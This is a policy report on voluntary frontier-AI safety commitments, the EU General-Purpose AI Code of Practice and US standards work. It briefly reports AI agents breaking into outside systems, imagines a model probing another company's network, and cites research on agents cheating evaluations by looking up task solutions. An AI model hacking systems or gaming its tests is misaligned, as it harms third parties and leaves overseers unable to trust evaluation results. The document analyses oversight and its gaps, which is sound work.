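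Frontier AI resembles this case in its large foreign companies, private data and vague early promises, but the harms differ. People disagree about what counts as disinformation, and a platform can remove a false post after someone complains. There is much more agreement that a working recipe for a biological weapon is dangerous, but nobody can recall it once a model has given it out. The stronger disinformation code also had the backing of a statute with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a platform that left the code still had to obey the law. A developer that leaves a voluntary testing agreement in Britain has no such legal duty.

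## What AI companies promised governments and what they did

AI companies have made three main sets of safety promises to governments: to the White House in July 2023, to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed all three. In 2024, companies added a promise to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. The 2026 accord does not include that promise and deals mainly with who checks a company's safety controls.

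### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The testers were to check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it was biased.

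The companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They agreed to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. The other four commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

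The companies said they were making these commitments immediately, but set no date for completing any of them. Some of the wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such a team could claim to have done. The White House did not appoint anyone to monitor the commitments.

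The promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model that matched GPT-4 without testing it under the agreement. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had joined. Most of these companies were behind the leaders, so the old wording would have exempted nearly everything they made. The new version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version covered smaller models that are weaker overall but dangerous in one field.

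Ten months later, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

In the July text, the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but this clause does not specify which regulations would qualify or who decides. California's law deals with safety frameworks and the EU AI Act with evaluations, but neither covers all eight subjects of the commitments, so a company could argue that the commitments have ended and a critic could dispute it.

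The commitments also outlasted the administration that obtained them. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments. Under their own terms, they remain in effect until a federal law covers the same subjects, and no such law exists.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, a more international group than in 2023. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection AI and IBM. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies, including Nvidia, had joined by February 2025.

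*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces, repeats nearly all of the 2023 list and adds a new duty. By the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, each company had to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would deal with severe risks. The summit is the only fixed deadline in the three sets of promises.

A framework has to include thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The company then tests the model. If it is over the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and checks whether they bring the risk back down. If the safeguards cannot do this, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

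Companies were to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but they chose the thresholds, designed the tests and judged the results themselves. They promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or disproportionately reveal commercial secrets, and to share more detail with governments in private. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks, so a company could keep the promise by reporting that none were.

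### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign. The accord's name follows an order Trump issued the same day. Business Standard reported that the order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows.

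The accord is one page long and describes four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks at cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
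4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model under test starts probing another company's network, the first layer should raise an alarm and stop it. The internal team should have confirmed beforehand that the alarm works, and the auditor should have confirmed this independently. If the alarm fails anyway, the board committee should hear about it from people other than the managers who want to release the model.

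The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. They used "will" when they promised to meet regularly and develop standards. They also wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In 2023, the White House had said that new laws would be needed.

The National Law Review notes several gaps. The accord sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, whether anyone must publish the results, or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

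| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, rising to 16 | 16, with others later | 6 |
| Main duties | Test, secure and report on new models | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; hold back models that exceed them | Run internal controls and have a team, an auditor and a board committee check them |
| Deadline | None | Framework by the February 2025 summit | None |
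| Monitoring | None beyond companies' own reports | Companies' own publications; private sharing with governments | An auditor that the company chooses |
| End or exit | Until similar regulations come into force | Companies may change their approach if they explain why in public | No provision |

### The dispute over the accord

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, says the framework is in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that it leaves questions unanswered.

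The National Law Review argues for this approach more fully, noting that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use independent testing because managers should not be the only people who judge their own controls. A broad duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them may outlast detailed technical requirements, as in Schuett and colleagues' case for principles over rules. Congress could later make the four layers compulsory and add standards for auditors, after companies had tried the layers under the accord.

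A former official at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) argues against the AI safety accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security threats and negotiates agreements with companies to reduce them. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official finds promising ideas in the accord but thinks it leaves others to work out how to meet those requirements. A government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove that a company broke a promise phrased that way. The accord also leaves companies with the same commercial reasons to keep developing more advanced AI.

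The objection to the wording is valid for the accord's main sentence, but the signatories also wrote, more firmly, that their companies "are committed to doing this". The lack of a deadline is a bigger problem. If one of the six companies still has no auditor in mid-2027, it can say that it is choosing one, and nothing in the accord would show that it is late.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so the audit can catch a broken control and still miss one that the company designed badly. For example, if a company sets its cyber alarm to go off only when a model attacks a hospital or a power grid, an auditor could find that the alarm works perfectly while the model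 breaks into small businesses unnoticed.

The accord is therefore most useful if a later agreement among the companies, or a law, adds dates, standards for auditors and a duty to publish. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the political terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which gives little reason to expect a law soon.

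### Scores for the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their own wording. For example, the commitment on model weights became three questions about whether the company has cybersecurity practices for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

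For each company and question, the researchers searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. A company got one point if its documents showed it had met that part of the commitment, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled the evidence about itself.

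OpenAI scored highest at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, equivalent to four. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, took the top six places with at least 60% each. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI.

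The eleven companies that scored zero on protecting their weights may have done nothing, or they may have protected them without saying so. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, and only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish its practices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security or business. On most other subjects, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws, companies have much less reason for secrecy, so a zero is stronger evidence of inaction.

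Some promises also didn't suit the companies that signed them. Several companies that largely don't develop models scored badly on protecting model weights, and Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off date, so its score is weak evidence of how it would have done with as much time as OpenAI.

Good results do not show that the commitments changed anything, as was also the case with the 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals. OpenAI, for example, was already red-teaming models before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, for instance after six months, on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

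### Scores for the Seoul frameworks

The simplest test of the Seoul promise is whether a company published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists 12 companies that had and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung, both original signatories, are on neither list. Governments did not penalize the companies that failed to publish.

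Stelling and colleagues then scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

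Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The signatories had agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them. If a company promises to stop when risk becomes "unacceptable" and decides for itself what that means, outsiders cannot tell when it should have stopped. Almost no company had a process for finding previously unknown kinds of risk.

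The frameworks were also weak on independent checks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. This is the best argument for the 2026 accord, because its second, third and fourth layers would fill gaps in many companies' frameworks. A framework combining the best practices from all 12 would score 75% on governance, which suggests that companies already know how to do much of this.

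The criteria are deliberately stricter than the Seoul text, which does not require a chief risk officer, for example, so an overall score of 18% does not mean that companies kept 18% of their Seoul promises. The scores also measure what a company wrote, which may be better or worse than what it does. A company could get full marks for having a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything dangerous. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

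xAI shows how far writing and conduct can differ. Its framework included a promise to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber skills. The final version came out the following month without them.

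Neither study measured whether a company followed its own rules when doing so hurt its business, which is what regulators most need to know. To find out, someone would need to see internal test results and the decisions managers made after reading them.

### How a promise lapses

A company can avoid breaking a voluntary promise by rewriting it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had included a pledge to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

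Anthropic had a serious argument for giving up its promise to stop. If one developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies may produce equally dangerous models a few months later. In the new policy, Anthropic also promised to disclose more through regular risk reports and safety roadmaps.

But a pause that depends on having a significant lead will rarely happen. No company has such a lead in a close race, so if every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause. Pressure to cut corners is also greatest in close races. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks already measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry.

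The change seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. But the Seoul text says that companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if they publish their reasons, and the pledge is in paragraph IV. A company can therefore argue that even the promise to stop is open to revision. The company needs no government's permission to revise it and does not have to give notice. A critic could reply that a company may change how it keeps risk within its limits but not whether it does, and no court or agency is responsible for settling the question.

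Anthropic at least made its change publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot tell whether a company weakened a safeguard because it learned the safeguard was useless or because it found it inconvenient.

### Legal force without a new law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, already gives the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) one way to enforce voluntary promises. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) points out that the AI companies made their promises publicly, so breaking them could count as deception. The FTC has treated other companies' broken public promises as deceptive.

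Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. It would have a strong case against an AI company that advertised that an independent auditor checks its controls when no auditor existed. The case would be much weaker if the company had said only that it believes companies should hire auditors, because the company may sincerely believe it. The objection to "believe" and "should" therefore applies to FTC enforcement too.

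Deception law also does little about a promise a company openly withdraws. The FTC can act if a company keeps advertising a pledge to pause while ignoring it. Once the company publicly drops the pledge, consumers are no longer misled about what it will do next. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a company to make vaguer promises, or to withdraw a promise before breaking it.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. In 2021, the Supreme Court also ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not recover money for consumers by going straight to court, as it usually had, which leaves a slower route with more conditions. Most cases end in a settlement, with the company agreeing to an order that often lasts 20 years. The order bars the false claim and may require a compliance programme and outside assessments. A company that violates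 the order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which can add up to a very large sum if the breach affects millions of users.

In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted outside assessments of its privacy practices every two years. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. The fine came eight years after the first settlement and only after a second set of accusations. A dangerous AI model could do its damage long before a regulator obtained even a first order.

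The 2019 settlement also required Facebook to run a privacy programme, appoint compliance officers, give an outside assessor more power and create an independent privacy committee on its board. These measures closely resemble the four layers in the 2026 accord. Facebook could face further penalties if it neglected them, but the six AI companies agreed to theirs without an enforceable order.

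## How codes and standards make promises checkable

A promise or legal duty to "manage severe risks" gives an inspector little to check. The inspector needs to know which risks count, which tests measure them, when the developer must run the tests, who may run them and what result is too dangerous. Codes of practice and technical standards supply these details. The most detailed of these for frontier AI is the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It is precise about timing and paperwork but much less precise about what level of risk is unacceptable.

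### How the EU code came about

The AI Act states the underlying duties briefly. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 56 directs the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice that supply the detail.

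Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics and campaigners, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of them were responsible for the safety and security chapter, including Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote Schuett and colleagues' argument for starting with binding principles. The EU's arrangement closely resembles that proposal, since the statute contains a broad duty and the code adds more specific measures.

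The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version, but they finished on 10 July, about ten weeks late. That left companies 23 days before the duties began to apply.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models. The chapter on these models in the final code has ten, although the drafters may have merged some commitments rather than dropped them. The third draft also contained no key performance indicators, such as the share of incidents that a company reports on time, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final code. The Act had asked for indicators "as appropriate", as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. The drafters tightened the reporting commitments instead, so the AI Office receives documents that it has to read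 and judge, with few figures that it can compare.

A legal critique in Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft of the code imposed more than the Act did, that the drafting process conflicted with EU procedure, and that the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the draft unchanged. This objection is stronger if the Commission makes a code binding on everyone than if companies can decline to sign it.

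### What a signatory has to do

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Each signatory must also look for other systemic risks that its own model might create.

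The company first writes a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. For each of the four risks, the framework must divide model capabilities into measurable tiers, including at least one beyond what the model can already do. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which gives officials some warning.

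The company then tests the model with methods that are at least "state of the art", including open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. It compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

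By the day of release, the AI Office should have a Model Report that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The report contains the results of all relevant evaluations and, for each one, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official can read these samples to see, for example, whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because a broken tool stopped it. If no independent outsider helped evaluate the model, the company must justify this.

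After release, the company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour are unchanged or it will release a better model in less than a month. It must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety measures, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

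If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. The company has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company then has 60 days after resolving the incident to file a final report.

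| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU safety and security chapter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Severe risks that the company identifies | Four named risks, plus others that the company identifies |
| Timing | Framework by February 2025 | Framework two weeks before release; report by release; regular updates |
| Outside testers | Company explains whether it used any | Company uses them or justifies not doing so |
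| Who sees the results | The public, with more detail for governments | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary |
| Limit | Company chooses it | Company chooses it, but must make it measurable and add a safety margin |
| Changes | Company explains them in public | Company records what changed and why, and tells the AI Office |

Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some of the Seoul frameworks without a clear justification. The last row fixes this problem. A signatory can still lower its standards, but the AI Office will have both versions of the framework and the company's reasons for the change.

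The limit is harder to check. Suppose two developers each decide that a model is too dangerous once it can break into half of a set of practice networks, and each has a model that breaks into 40%. One adds a safety margin of 5 percentage points, treats its result as 45% and releases the model. The other adds 15 points, treats its result as 55% and has to add safeguards before release. Both may have followed the chapter, because it requires only an "appropriate" margin. Unlike any outsider, the AI Office can compare the two companies' reports and ask the first why its margin is so small.

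### Who signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the EU AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

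Bommasani and colleagues named eight frontier developers in March 2025. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) have accepted the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Tencent have not, but the duties in Article 55 still apply to them if they put a systemic-risk model on the European market.

The chapter requires much more of some companies than they were doing. When Stelling and colleagues checked, Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, and under the code it will need one for any systemic-risk model. xAI removed specific danger thresholds from its framework in August 2025, but as a signatory it needs measurable tiers. The public may never see those tiers in full, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

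The AI Office said in the European Commission's *General FAQ* that it would treat signatories that did not implement everything from the first day as acting in good faith, and would help them catch up. It gave no end date for this leniency.

### What a signature is worth in law

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but not merely for breaking the code. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Digital Policy Alert dates the Commission's opinion to 1 August 2025, the day before the duties started.

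Signing the code mainly makes a company's dealings with its regulator easier. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with each item in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models throughout their lifecycle. Although the code is voluntary, it therefore sets the benchmark even for companies that reject it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, so a company that doesn't sign can still face enforcement.

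A harmonised standard would protect a company more than a code would. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and published it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. This means they are legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Article 40 of the AI Act extends this presumption to general-purpose models.

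Suppose two developers run the same cyber tests, one under a harmonised standard and the other under the code, and the Commission suspects that both tested too little. The Commission would have to overcome a legal presumption in favour of the first developer, for example by showing that the standard did not cover the relevant duty. The second developer can offer its adherence to the code as evidence, but Samwald and colleagues wrote that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission has said it intends to focus on the code, which narrows the gap in practice, but it said so in a list of questions and answers, which is easier to change than a statute.

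The Act treats the code as a stopgap. Under Article 55(2), developers of systemic-risk models may rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", and none exists for frontier models yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to request more standards, but these are for high-risk systems, whose standards are already late. Developers of frontier models may therefore rely on the code for years.

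The Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if the experts could not finish a code by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found the code inadequate. It would do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. This threat was unusually credible because Parliament had already passed that law. Companies that disliked the drafts knew that, without a code, they might face mandatory rules.

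The 2026 amendment kept that fallback but removed the Commission's power, under the original Article 56, to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. BILL, a legislative tracker, lists the deletion, and the paragraph's new wording omits the power. The Commission can still assess a code and publish its verdict, but it can no longer make a voluntary code binding on everyone by approving it. This largely answers the complaint in Verfassungsblog. To bind a company such as Meta to particular methods, the Commission would have to find the code inadequate and write common rules.

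### American guidance without a statute

In the United States, the equivalent work belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes the center's mission as helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. No federal law requires a frontier developer to follow the resulting standards or to show that it has an equally good alternative.

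CAISI's most relevant document for evaluators is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on which NIST took comments until 31 March 2026. It describes preliminary good practice for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. It is mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. An auditor under the White House accord could use it to judge whether a developer's test was sound. It would not help the auditor assess a study of whether a model helps human novices in a laboratory, which is a different type of evaluation. It also would not settle who is independent enough to run a test, though the EU chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

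A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. For example, if a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and those tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be 50% or 70%, so a developer with a danger threshold of 65% cannot tell which side of it the model is on. Cutting the margin of error to 3 points would take about 1,000 tasks. If a rule sets a threshold but doesn't say how large the test must be, a model that exceeds the threshold could pass by chance.

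NIST AI 800-4 covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI has also published research on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. For instance, an agent with internet access may look up the solution to a task, so its score no longer measures the skill the evaluator wanted to test.

Some of this work is international. CAISI founded a network of government bodies that now has ten members, including the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Kenya. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the key practices the network agreed on and the questions its members have not settled. If the members settle enough of these questions, European standards committees could use the results. The EU chapter already lets signatories draw on international standards.

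American guidance can gain force through federal contracts and through rules against deceptive advertising. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A developer that wants federal customers may therefore have to take CAISI's methods seriously. A developer that falsely advertises that it follows a NIST document risks a deception case from the FTC. Neither route applies to a company that sells only to private customers and does not claim to follow the guidance.

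CAISI has an advantage because it runs tests as well as writing about them. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it made those agreements. It has also evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. DeepSeek has not signed the EU code, but CAISI did not need either developer's consent because anyone can download the models' weights.

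But checking American companies' safety promises is only a small part of CAISI's job. In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented slides listing five focus areas (NIST, 2026). Three were about spreading American AI at home, promoting it abroad and tracking competition with China, and the other two were about secure deployment and protection from adversaries. CAISI's mission also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which could put it at odds with the European officials who enforce the code.

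### Companies and their own test

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* recounts how EU policymakers long considered codes too weak for serious regulation and only gradually came to rely on them. The usual argument for codes is speed, but the record so far is mixed. Experts took a little over nine months to write the GPAI code, while the EU proposed and adopted its 2026 amendments to the AI Act in under eight. Those amendments faced an urgent deadline, and many statutes take far longer, but a code with a thousand contributors is not necessarily quick to write. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, which is slow in an industry that replaces its best models within months.

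The code can adapt faster through its wording. The text, by Samwald and colleagues, repeatedly requires "state of the art" methods, defined as going beyond best practice. If researchers find a better way to test for biological risk, signatories may have to adopt it even if the text hasn't been amended. A number in a statute doesn't update this way. The AI Office can also issue guidance between reviews, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently.

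The same flexibility gives companies a large say in what the code means. The chapter defines "best practice" as whatever developers of systemic-risk models accept as best at the time. If all of them run similar weak tests, those tests could become the benchmark. The demand for the state of the art is supposed to prevent this, but many of the people who know what the state of the art is work for the companies. Stelling and colleagues found a wide gap between the median framework and the best existing practices. An AI Office that accepts the median as normal would lock in poor practice, while one that insists on the best existing example of each measure could triple the standard.

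One provision does preserve older practice. A company can skip some duties, such as the six-monthly updates, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model already on the market before July 2025 can serve as that reference, even though it never went through the code's risk assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This does little harm at the frontier, because a new model with higher scores on the relevant tests will generally not qualify. It matters more for weaker models, because risks that the older model's tests missed may go unnoticed in them too.

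CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the chapter as a minimum standard that may shape what other countries expect of frontier developers. If other governments copy it, weak practices could become harder to change. The chapter could also help those governments, because a regulator in Australia or Britain could ask a company for the report it already gives the AI Office.

Excluding companies from the drafting would not solve the problem, since they have the models, the test results and much of the expertise. Writing about California, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that companies should design their own risk management, but want public bodies to be able to verify the companies' claims, and warn that the state needs more capable evaluators to do so. Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair of the EU chapter. Europe needs capable evaluators too, because the usefulness of a Model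 Report depends on how well officials can assess it.

The AI Office's power to raise the standard also depends on how it treats companies outside the code. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign each new version. Suppose following the code costs a company 20 units a year. Proving compliance independently would cost it 27, made up of 12 for safety work and 15 for extra paperwork, information requests and legal uncertainty, so it signs. If an update raises the cost of the code to 30, leaving becomes cheaper. The AI Office can prevent this by demanding equally good safety work from companies outside the code, which would raise the 12 units that safety work costs them. How strictly it assesses Meta's alternative will therefore affect how demanding the next version can be.

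## How the European Union phases in and postpones binding duties

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act, which became law on 1 August 2024, is not. The Act's rules for general-purpose models phase in over three years. The duties started on 2 August 2025, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. Lawmakers have not changed these dates, but they postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, in an amendment that took effect six days before most of those duties were due to start.

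### Why each step took a year

Most of the Act was due to apply two years after it became law, but the chapter on general-purpose models was due to apply a year earlier, according to the original timetable reproduced in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024). The Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, give the rapid pace of the technology as the reason. Lawmakers could hardly have set an earlier date, because the duties are briefly worded and companies needed to know how to comply. Experts spent most of that year writing the code, while the Commission wrote guidelines on which models the chapter covers and a template for summarising training data. These documents were not published until July 2025.

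Lawmakers then left a year between the duties and the powers to enforce them. They delayed the fines in Article 101 and the Commission's powers to demand information and inspect models until August 2026. Until then, companies could decline to answer the Commission's questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that information requests and access to models would become mandatory only in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

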